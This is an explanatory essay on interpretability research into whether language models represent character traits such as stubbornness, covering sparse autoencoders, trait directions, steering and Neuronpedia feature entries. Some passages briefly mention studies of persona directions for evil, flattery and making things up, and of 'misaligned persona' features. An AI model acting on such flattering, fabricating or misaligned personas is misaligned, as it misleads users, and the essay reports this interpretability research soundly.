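# Whether language models represent character traits such as stubbornness as internal features

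## Tokens, activations, features and traits

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Anyone with full access to a model can record every number it computes, but the numbers aren't labeled with their meanings. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they represent.

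Interpretability researchers have looked for character traits inside language models. When a model processes a story about a stubborn person, some of its internal activity rises with the stubbornness, sometimes in passages that contain neither "stubborn" nor any similar word. Researchers disagree about what this shows. One view is that models represent traits. Another is that models only continue patterns of words, and stories about stubborn people have distinctive patterns. A third, more sceptical view is that the "features" are products of the tools researchers use to find them. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how a model turns text into numbers and how researchers search those numbers, as well as clarity about what it means to say that a model "has" a feature for stubbornness.

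### From text to activations

Before a model can process a text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". The list of possible tokens is fixed before training starts. At each position, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next, given the tokens so far. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might give the highest probability to "be". The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a long answer is a series of single-token predictions.

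A language model is trained in two stages. Pretraining automatically adjusts its weights, the numbers that govern its computations, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge body of text. Post-training then adjusts the same weights using sample conversations and human rankings of answers, which turns the text completer into an assistant.

Between the input and the prediction lie the layers, often several dozen. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens in the text. The other part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), works on each token's list separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the result as a running sum:

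r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r(i) is the list for one token after layer i, a(i) is what attention adds, and m(i) is what the MLP adds. Each r(i) is an activation. Attention lets the activation at the word "bridge" halfway through a story carry information about who is driving to the bridge and what has happened to them so far. This is why it makes sense to look for character traits in activations.

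### Why researchers look for directions

A single neuron, one of the numbers computed inside an MLP, is often a poor guide to what a model is representing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. If a neuron that responded to stubbornness had a similar mixture of triggers, its activity during a story would be only weak evidence that the model was representing stubbornness.

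The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over many neurons and using each neuron for many properties. This can work because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and because only a few properties matter at any one token. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation, and a feature is a direction that is supposed to represent one property.

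Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two assumptions behind this picture. The vectors of features that are present together add up, and a more intense property has a longer vector in the same direction. If a model did not represent stubbornness this way, the standard tools would measure it badly or miss it.

Researchers have not settled how far features differ from neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) compared features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with the neurons in all earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. Arora and colleagues (2026), however, found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, accounted almost completely for the choice between singular and plural verbs. Explaining that choice with learned features took about as many units.

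*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders, tools that learn features by imitating what an MLP does to its input. In late layers, roughly half of the active features each matched a single neuron. At their strongest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as the transcoder features, but over a wider range they mixed topics. These results are a reason not to rule out a stubbornness neuron in advance. It still makes sense to search among directions, because each neuron adds to the running sum along its own fixed direction and is therefore included in the search.

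### The tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a finished model. It gets no list of properties to look for. It turns an activation x into a list f of feature strengths and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the second formula treats the activation as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training looks for the weights that minimise

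loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with feature strength and so favors leaving most features at zero. Templeton and colleagues multiply each f_i by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long. Researchers choose λ and the number of features rather than deriving them from the model under study.

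An SAE's dictionary is the full set of features it learns. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

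The features in a dictionary are unnamed at first. Usually another language model is given the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label, such as "being unyielding or unbending" for a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features. Because the label is based on passages where the feature was active, it gives some idea of the feature's specificity, meaning how likely the concept is to be present when the feature is active. Anthropic found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is how likely the feature is to be active when the concept is present. Sensitivity is probably even harder to measure for a trait such as stubbornness, because people can be stubborn in so many ways.

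The trait direction is a simpler tool, for researchers who already know which trait they want:

v = (average activation on text showing the trait) − (average activation on text showing its opposite)

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, computed such directions for 385 pairs of opposites, such as joyful and miserable, in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. For each end of a pair, they had the model play five fictional characters in ten situations, three times each, which gave 150 candidate answers. They kept the answers that a second model identified as clearly showing the trait, averaged the activations at layer 20 (3,584 numbers per token) for each end, and subtracted one average from the other. Because these activations come from the model's own role-play, a separate test is needed to show whether the same direction is active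 when the model reads about somebody else.

Given v, a researcher can multiply each number in a new activation by the matching number in v and add up the products. The sum measures how far the activation points along v. Comparing the sum with a threshold makes a very simple probe, a classifier that detects a property from activations.

Steering changes the activation instead of reading it. While the model runs, the researcher replaces x with

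x + αv

and watches what happens to the output. The number α sets the strength. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did this at a middle layer and at every token, with α scaled to the typical size of activations there. Templeton and colleagues used a variant in which they held one SAE feature at a fixed value. With a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Strong steering can also have side effects. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from their usual assistant manner, the answers often turned mystical and theatrical.

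### A worked case with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers each and must represent three properties: stubbornness, driving and bad weather. Their directions are (0.6, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8) and (−1, 0), each of length 1. When a property is present, the model adds five times its direction to the activation. The right-hand column below gives the reading along the stubbornness direction, which is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second.

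| Text about | Activation | Reading for stubbornness |
|---|---|---|
| a stubborn person at dinner | (3, 4) | 5 |
| a stubborn person driving | (6, 0) | 3.6 |
| a compliant person at dinner | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a compliant person driving | (3, −4) | −1.4 |
| a storm | (−5, 0) | −3 |

Neither number identifies stubbornness by itself. The first is 3 for both the stubborn diner and the compliant driver, and the second is 0 for the stubborn driver. The reading along the direction is higher for both stubborn people than for everything else, although driving also affects it.

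An SAE whose encoder uses these three directions, with zero offsets, gives the stubborn diner raw scores of 5, −1.4 and −3. ReLU turns them into 5, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. For the stubborn driver, the strengths are 3.6, 3.6 and 0. The right two features are active but too weak, so the decoder rebuilds (4.32, 0) instead of (6, 0).

If the dictionary has room for a fourth feature, it could store the direction (1, 0), "stubborn driving", and rebuild (6, 0) perfectly at strength 6, for a penalty of 6. An exact rebuild from stubbornness and driving needs strengths of 5 and 5, for a penalty of 10. If stubborn drivers are common in the training text, the penalty therefore favours the merged feature, even though this model by construction adds two separate properties. The merged feature would then be an artefact, a result of the method of analysis and not of the model.

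The trait direction is accurate here, provided both groups of texts cover the same situations. The two stubborn people have an average activation of (4.5, 2) and the two compliant people (1.5, −2). The difference is (3, 4), five times the true direction, and the driving cancels because each group has one driver. If all the stubborn people were drivers and all the compliant people were diners, the difference would be (6, 0), which is equal parts stubbornness and driving, and the researcher could not tell this from the calculation alone.

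Steering adds (3, 4) to the compliant driver's activation. The result is (6, 0), the same as the stubborn driver's activation, so the later layers will process the two the same way. In a real model, nobody knows the true directions beforehand, so the tools can't be checked against them.

### What counts as a trait

Geng and colleagues describe traits as stable characteristics, such as stubbornness, that people infer from how someone speaks and acts. When we call someone stubborn, we expect them to resist advice at other times and on other subjects.

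Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the activations. These directions tracked the emotion relevant to the current token. They did not continuously represent how a particular character felt, though the model could recover that by attending to earlier tokens. Traits last longer than emotions, but models might represent them in the same way, in which case a search for a signal that stays active throughout a story would miss them.

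The usual SAE is also awkward for studying lasting properties, since it handles one token at a time. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that many of its features concern syntax or particular tokens. In one experiment reported there, researchers averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. A judge model preferred the resulting features to ordinary ones as a description of the turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying the right turn among ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features), because ordinary features often identify specific phrases.

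Traits of people described in a text also differ from traits of the model's own assistant persona. Post-training teaches a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, and much of the research concerns that character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), for example, studies directions for evil, flattery and making things up that the model shows in its own answers. A direction that makes the assistant stubborn may or may not be active when the same model processes a text about a stubborn farmer.

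### Three readings of "only token completion"

People who doubt that models represent traits often object that a model only completes tokens. This objection can mean at least three things, which need different replies.

The claim that a language model just predicts the next token can be read as a description of its task. Read this way, the claim is true, since pretraining rewards good predictions of the next token and the model outputs a probability for each possible one, although post-training also optimises for other things. But the description is compatible with any inner mechanism. *Beyond Pattern Matching* explains this using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. Two programs could both predict a stubborn character's next move token by token, one from counts of word sequences and the other by first working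 out what the character is like. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from the training objective that a model does nothing but predict tokens. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, similarly accepts next-token prediction as a description of how base models learn, but not as a complete account of the systems that people use.

The phrase can also be a claim about the mechanism, that the model contains only statistics about which words tend to follow which. This claim goes well beyond describing the task, and it may be false. Experiments on activations provide direct evidence about it.

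The phrase can also mean that the model shuffles words that have no meaning for it, which is what the label "stochastic parrot" usually stands for. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) separates this idea from the claim about prediction, because a mechanism for predicting the next word could, at least in principle, also use words meaningfully. Someone could likewise accept that a model has a stubbornness feature and relies on it, but deny that the model means anything by "stubborn". More measurements of activations would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what meaning requires.

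### Marta and the bridge

Four short passages help to keep the possibilities apart. They are inventions, not items from any experiment.

- The bridge: "The man at the petrol station told Marta that the bridge was closed. The woman at the bakery told her the same. Marta drove to the bridge anyway."
- The stain: "The stubborn stain on the tablecloth survived a third wash."
- The good reason: "Twice the clerk told Ines that there was no such file. Ines had held it in her hands on Monday, and she asked him to look again."
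- The brother, who follows Marta in the same story: "Marta's brother had heard both warnings too. He turned the car round and went home."

The bridge passage contains no trait word (a word that names a trait), yet many readers would call Marta stubborn. One drive is thin evidence of a lasting tendency, and she may have had an urgent errand across the river. The stain passage contains the trait word but describes nobody with the trait. A feature that is active on the stain passage but not on Marta's tracks the word, not the trait. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) says a personality feature should capture the meaning of a trait rather than a particular wording, and passages like Marta's can test this. Ines, like Marta, persists against repeated advice, but she has good reason. A feature that responds equally to both women may represent persistence, or people contradicting each other.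 The brother's passage has the same road, the same warnings and most of the same words as Marta's, but he acts differently.

### Four claims about one trait

The statement that a model represents Marta's stubbornness can stand for four claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that the trait can be decoded from the activations. A probe would show this if it could separate stubborn characters from compliant ones in passages it was not trained on. As Millière and Buckner point out, such decoding is only correlational. The activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

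The claim that the model has a single feature or direction for stubbornness, rather than a combination of others, is stronger. A model could carry all the relevant information in separate features for "ignores warnings" and "repeats an action", and a probe would combine them. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify by combining features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". A dictionary can also miss things the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Failure to find a stubbornness feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks one.

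A further claim is that the feature is tied to the right person. When Marta and her brother appear in the same story, a feature might be active throughout because somebody in it is stubborn, without linking the trait to Marta. To show that link, an experiment has to find a difference in activation between the two characters that stays with the stubborn one when the names or the order of the sentences change.

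The last claim is that the model uses the trait to predict what Marta does next. Testing this requires changing the model's activations. Millière and Buckner give a grammatical example: when researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at choosing the matching verb. For Marta, one would remove the stubbornness direction and check whether "she turned back" becomes more likely and whether the predictions about her brother stay the same. Steering is a weaker test. If adding the direction to a neutral story makes a character act stubbornly, the later layers respond to the direction, but the model might still rely on something else when it reads an ordinary story about a stubborn woman.

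## The case that models represent traits

People who think models represent traits usually argue first from the training task and then from activations. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pretrained model to an author who has to understand the characters to write the next line. In one example, the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that writing this requires modeling what Linda and David believe, intend and want. They add that predicting a web forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their personality traits.

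Sofroniew and colleagues make the same argument about emotions, but more cautiously. A frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, so representing emotional states is "likely helpful" for prediction. Much of the dispute about traits depends on the difference between "requires" and "likely helpful".

### The argument from prediction

Spelled out for traits, the argument runs as follows.

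1. What people in a text do next depends partly on their character. If a police officer at the bridge tells Marta to turn back, she is more likely to argue if she is stubborn.
2. Many wordings can convey one character. A writer can show stubbornness through two ignored warnings, a refused apology or a forty-year feud over a hedge. No training text contains every such cue together with every later action.
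3. A model can therefore predict better, or with less machinery, if it works out the trait from whatever cues it has and bases many predictions on the result.
4. Training rewards good prediction, so it produces a network that computes the trait once and reuses it.

A model that represents a trait needs fewer links between cues and later behaviour. With 1,000 kinds of cue and 1,000 kinds of behaviour, linking every cue directly to every behaviour takes a million links, while linking each cue to the trait and the trait to each behaviour takes 2,000. The model can also connect a cue and a behaviour that never appeared together in training.

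Probability theory gives the same idea a compact form:

P(she argues) = P(stubborn) × P(argues if stubborn) + P(not stubborn) × P(argues if not stubborn)

Suppose the story so far makes it 70% likely that Marta is stubborn, and that stubborn drivers argue 80% of the time and other drivers 10%. The chance that she argues is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. But the equation would still hold if a model reached 0.59 by combining many separate cues, without computing anything that corresponds to "stubborn".

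So the claims about people and texts are fairly safe, and a shared computation would plausibly be efficient, but the argument assumes that training actually finds one.

### Evidence that training finds the shared cause

Andreas (2022) made an early version of the argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The paper argues that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of other people mentioned in it, and that these representations then affect the models' predictions. Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia that had three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a set B, and the third believed both sets, including their contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of their articles, without labels showing who wrote which. A probe on the network's activations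 at the fifth token still identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average activation for A-type articles, it generated propositions from A 89% of the time.

Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single neuron came to track whether a review was favourable. It predicted the verdicts of film reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at an extreme value controlled the tone of the reviews that the network wrote. However, the most useful thing to know about almost any review is whether it is favourable, while stubbornness matters in only a small part of the text a language model processes. Both experiments also concern the writer of the text, whereas Marta is someone the text describes.

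*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) offers more formal support. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next token produced by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal predictor of such data keeps track of a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted. Using linear regression, the researchers found the same fractal in the network's 64-number activations. It emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

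Another of their processes has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A network that represented only what it needed to predict the next token could merge these states. The trained transformer kept them distinct. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). This matters for traits because Marta's stubbornness often has no effect on the next word but strongly affects the text a page later.

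### Evidence that it need not

*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sequences, a model can predict the next token well even though its final internal state is not a belief state. The theorem covers only the final state, so the information might still be present in earlier layers. Shai and colleagues observed roughly this in the process with 36 belief states, where they could recover the full geometry only by combining the activations of all layers.

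Planetary motion is a closer parallel to character, since a force explains many different orbits much as a trait explains many different actions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately but, when trained further to predict forces, gave answers that followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. On the board game Othello, models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next rather than the full board position. A language model that worked this way might treat two characters alike whenever the same words were likely to follow, even if one was stubborn and the other merely in a hurry. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the forces failed to emerge and connects this to inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

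The most direct challenge to "compute once and reuse" is *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. One evolved on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned the picture by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The evolved network had an orderly internal structure. In the trained network, single concepts were split into disconnected pieces that did the same job in different places, and unrelated concepts were entangled. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation.

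A fractured representation of stubbornness might consist of one mechanism for stubborn toddlers in parenting forums, another for stubborn generals in history books and a third for stubborn detectives. The model could predict all three well without having a general stubbornness feature. Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one image, and they hypothesize that large models have fractured representations too. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a term to the training objective to encourage unified representations, on the premise that low error alone does not reliably produce them.

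Marks and colleagues reply with evidence from large models. They point to features for flattery, secrecy and sarcasm that are strongly active on pretraining text in which humans show those traits. When researchers add these features to the assistant's activations, it shows the same traits, so the model is reusing a feature across quite different characters. They also acknowledge a possible bias in the evidence, since representations that a model reuses may be easier to interpret than others, and researchers would then find them disproportionately often.

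### One feature, or a direction in a shared space

In the stronger version of this view, a model has one feature per trait, which is active when somebody in the text shows the trait and inactive otherwise. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of tools for studying the company's Gemma models, comes with a similar description of a feature as "essentially a detector" for a specific concept. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) argues that the sparsity of SAEs makes them well suited to isolating complex attributes such as personality traits.

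The moderate version holds only that a trait corresponds to a direction in a space shared with other traits. Stubbornness might then lie close to inflexibility, somewhat further from determination, and opposite compliance, without having a feature of its own. Lu and colleagues treated traits this way when they computed directions for 240 of them, from "speculative" to "acerbic", and looked for the main axes along which they differed. Geng and colleagues did the same with 385 directions and found two dominant axes, social warmth and intellectual competence, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of each other. The model's directions also relate to each other much as traits do in human ratings of characters.

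Several results fit the moderate version better. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that ranks sets of SAE features for each personality trait, including features that promote the trait and features that suppress it. Marks and colleagues report that a direction for "evil" breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) examines activations for 14 personas, including the Big Five personality traits. The personas separated clearly only in the last third of the layers. Some personas shared part of their activations, and the overlap was largest among ethical outlooks, at 17.6% of the numbers in an activation. The texts were statements such as "I am quiet and don't socialize much", so the results show how a model processes people who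 describe themselves, which may differ from how it processes Marta.

The moderate version is also harder to refute. Subtracting one average activation from another always yields a direction, whether or not the model represents the trait, so finding 385 directions is weak evidence that the model represents those traits. To count as evidence, a direction has to work on texts that weren't used to compute it. The strong version is easier to refute because it predicts a single feature that is active on Marta and inactive on both the stain and Ines.

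Neither version implies that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the emotion representations they found do not imply subjective experience. Andreas also denies that the argument makes language models human-like in any general sense. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences, and their account of characters does not depend on it. A model can also represent Marta's stubbornness without being stubborn itself, just as a novelist can portray a stubborn man without sharing the trait.

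### The 2024 features from Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the confidence that models have features for abstract notions comes from the feature dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues published for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. Anthropic has since replaced that model, but the examples from that work still influence the discussion.

Some features were active across languages, so they were not tied to one string of letters. Templeton and colleagues ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge through the model in several languages, including Greek and Korean, and the bridge feature had the highest average activity of all features each time. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the dictionary only on text.

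Other features represented ideas with no fixed appearance. A feature for backdoors in computer code was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. All of these involve secret access. If a model can group code with jewellery on that basis, it is more plausible that it could also group ignoring a road closure with refusing to apologise, as examples of stubbornness.

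In the example closest to a character trait, Templeton and colleagues gave a model a passage in which John says he wants to be alone right now, ending with "John feels" for the model to complete. The two features that did most to favour "sad" over "happy" were one for needing to be alone and one for sadness. Other strongly active features responded only to the word "alone" or to "be" in phrases like "want to be". Features for words and features for states of mind were active together, so finding one kind does not rule out the other. However, wanting to be alone is a passing state and John states it outright, so the example does not show that models represent a lasting trait, such as stubbornness, when the text never names it.

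The same dictionaries also cast doubt on the strong version of the claim, that each trait has one feature. The dictionary with a million features had one for San Francisco, the one with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, each more specific. A stubbornness feature might split in the same way, into features for stubborn children, stubborn negotiators and so on. Whether a trait had one feature would then depend on the size of the dictionary, which suggests to sceptics that what counts as a feature is determined by the method.

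Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into their findings. They noted that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and a feature for deception shows at most that a model knows about lies.

### How to read a published feature

Anyone can look up candidate features for stubbornness on Neuronpedia. A typical entry has a label, lists of the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses, and a density, which is the share of tokens in a large sample that activated the feature.

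*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), the source of one of the dictionaries below, describes how features were labeled. The original model processed 500,000 samples of chat and 500,000 of pretraining text, and the software kept the 20 samples of each kind that activated each feature most strongly. For the features that needed a label, Claude read top examples and suggested a description, so a label is a guess about the samples where the feature is most active.

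The calculation of promoted tokens uses no passages. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the table that turns a model's final activation into a score for every token. The result shows which tokens become more likely if the direction goes straight to the output. Whether the feature is active depends on the encoder, which has its own weights. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder as reading and the decoder as writing. A feature that promotes "stubborn" may therefore be active on descriptions of stubborn people, or just before the word "stubborn" for purely grammatical reasons.

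How misleading the promoted tokens are depends on the model. Liu and Deng compared them with the tokens that the encoder is tuned to recognise. The two are closely aligned in Gemma 2, which uses one table for both input and output tokens. They diverge in Llama 3.1 8B, where features in early layers mostly recognise input tokens and those in late layers mostly promote output tokens. Promoted tokens do reflect a real effect on the output. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature with a coherent list of promoted tokens changed the top token's score more than switching off a comparable feature without one. But only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models had coherent lists by Liu and Deng's criteria.

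The most informative part of an entry would be the passages on which the feature is active, since they could show whether it responds to people like Marta. All the stubbornness entries discussed here show "No Known Activations" instead of these passages. The features must sometimes be active, because the same entries give densities above zero. The only evidence in the entries is therefore the labels, the promoted tokens and the densities.

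### Four entries for stubbornness

| Feature | Label | Among the most promoted tokens | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned), layer 9, no. 7071 | "being unyielding or unbending" | stubborn, obstinate, inflexible, rigid, rígido | 0.113% of tokens |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10, no. 8145 | "phrases indicating strong will and determination" | stubborn, persistence, obstinate, tenacious, perseverance | 0.365% |
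| Gemma 2 9B, layer 27, no. 9057 | "discussions about established rules, laws, and traditions" (shortened) | stubbornly, cannot, immovable, stuck, irreversible | 0.642% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (instruction-tuned), layer 11, no. 65465 | "stubborn/born" | stubborn, obst, hw, UB, tablespoon | 0.005% |

No. 7071 is the best candidate for a stubbornness feature. Its promoted tokens match its label and include a Spanish and Portuguese word, and another label on Neuronpedia includes stubbornness and rigidity "in behavior or attitudes". The feature is active on 0.113% of tokens, or more than a hundred times in a text as long as a novel. Few texts use "stubborn" and its synonyms that often, so the feature probably responds to other things as well. These could equally be people who will not budge, strict timetables or stiff materials, since "rigid" applies to all of them. The entry supports the claim that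 the model has a direction associated with this family of words in more than one language, but only paraphrase tests can show whether the direction concerns people and whether it is active when no such word appears.

Neuronpedia's label for feature 8145 sounds like praise, but the feature's top promoted token is "stubborn". The feature appears to cover both Marta and Ines, even though whether persistence is reasonable is a large part of what people mean by calling someone stubborn. It would therefore be a poor detector of stubbornness on the strong version, but on the moderate version it could be one of several features that together identify the trait, with another representing the lack of good reason. The SAE may also have merged two things that the model keeps separate, since its dictionary has only 16,384 features.

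A smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, has similar mixtures. At layer 5, Neuronpedia lists a feature for "persistence and insistence" that promotes "insist" most and "stubborn" tenth, though the scores are so close (1.36 and 1.22) that the order means little. A feature at layer 18 promotes "refusal" slightly more than "stubborn" and has three labels on Neuronpedia. One, from a method that pairs tokens with activations, describes defiance or refusal where authority or rules are involved. The other two mention "stubbornness", but they come from a method that, judging by its name, also uses the promoted tokens, so they are probably not independent evidence.

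Neuronpedia labels feature 9057 as discussions of rules, laws and traditions, which seems to contradict the tokens it promotes, such as "stubbornly", "immovable" and "irreversible". One explanation is that the feature represents things that do not change, including laws and traditions. If so, it might be active on a stubborn stain as readily as on a stubborn person. It is active on about one token in 156, far too often for a character trait. The entry is weak evidence for a stubbornness feature, but it fits the idea that a model represents the trait partly through more general concepts, such as being fixed.

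An older dictionary for Gemma 2B, a predecessor of these models, has the opposite mismatch. Neuronpedia labels one of its features "words related to stubbornness or reluctance to listen to opposing viewpoints", which describes the trait better than any of the other labels. The tokens this feature promotes are mostly fragments of Italian words, along with *camicia* ("shirt"). The label may be wrong, but the Italian fragments are not good evidence against it, because most features have no coherent list of promoted tokens.

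Feature 65465, from Llama, looks like a feature for the word "stubborn". Neuronpedia labels it "stubborn/born", the word and its ending, and it is active on only one token in 20,000. The tokens it promotes help little, because only the top two seem related: "stubborn" scores 0.11 and "obst", presumably the start of "obstinate", scores 0.08. Next come "tablespoon" and "Kanye" at 0.06, the same size as the scores of the suppressed tokens. A word feature fits the view that models only track words, but the trait could be represented elsewhere among the dictionary's 131,072 features or spread over several. The same project's dictionary for another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has features that Claude described as detecting mischievous characters and the evil intentions of fictional villains.

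### Entries from Gemma 3

*Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, covers the newer Gemma 3 models. Neuronpedia labels feature 218152, at layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter version, "asserting independence or autonomy". The token it promotes most is "stubborn" (0.70, against 0.46 for "autonomy"), and it also promotes Hindi and Chinese words for stubbornness. The feature comes from a transcoder, so it represents something that the layer's MLP adds to the running sum. It is active on only about one token in 33,000, but the sample consists of conversations with chatbots, where stubborn characters may be rarer than in novels. The assertions of independence may come from users or from the assistant itself.

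Perseverance has a separate feature at the same layer, no. 14925. According to Neuronpedia, it promotes "perseverance", "resilience", "courage" and a flexed-biceps emoji, and "stubborn" is not among its top ten tokens. Gemma 3 therefore appears to separate perseverance from stubbornness, which no. 8145 in Gemma 2 combined. This would support the strong version if the difference came from the models, but it may come from the dictionaries. The Gemma 3 dictionaries have about 262,000 features each, sixteen times as many as the one that contains no. 8145, and a larger dictionary can split a feature that a smaller one merges even when the model is the same.

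## The case that models only continue word patterns

The evidence in the Neuronpedia entries consists almost entirely of words, and sceptics think that relations among words are all a language model has. Some of them, most prominently the linguist Emily Bender, argue that a model cannot learn what "stubborn" means from text alone. A narrower argument, which is easier to test, is that the way writers combine words may carry so much information about traits that a model could seem to represent Marta's stubbornness while tracking only words.

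### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set out the argument about meaning. They call any observable realisation of language form, whether it is ink on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, such as informing someone or asking for a favour. M is the set of all pairs (e, i) in which people can use e to evoke i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. The intent can concern an invented world, so the definition also covers fiction. For example, an author who writes "Marta drove to the bridge anyway" may want readers to picture a woman who doesn't listen.

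During pretraining, a language model sees expressions but not the communicative intents behind them. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between the two. They conclude that the model has no signal from which to learn this relation, and that more text would not help because it only adds more expressions.

Their best-known illustration has two English speakers, A and B, living on separate islands and exchanging messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen any of the things they talk about, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that after similar messages, and A interprets the reply as meaningful. Then a bear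 chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it cannot connect the words with things in the world.

The story was a poor forecast of what models would be able to write. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice in such cases. But the argument does not depend on failures like GPT-2's. Bender and Koller suggest that if a system that had only seen unpaired texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. This makes the argument very hard to refute by pointing to anything a model does, and finding a stubbornness feature would not refute it either.

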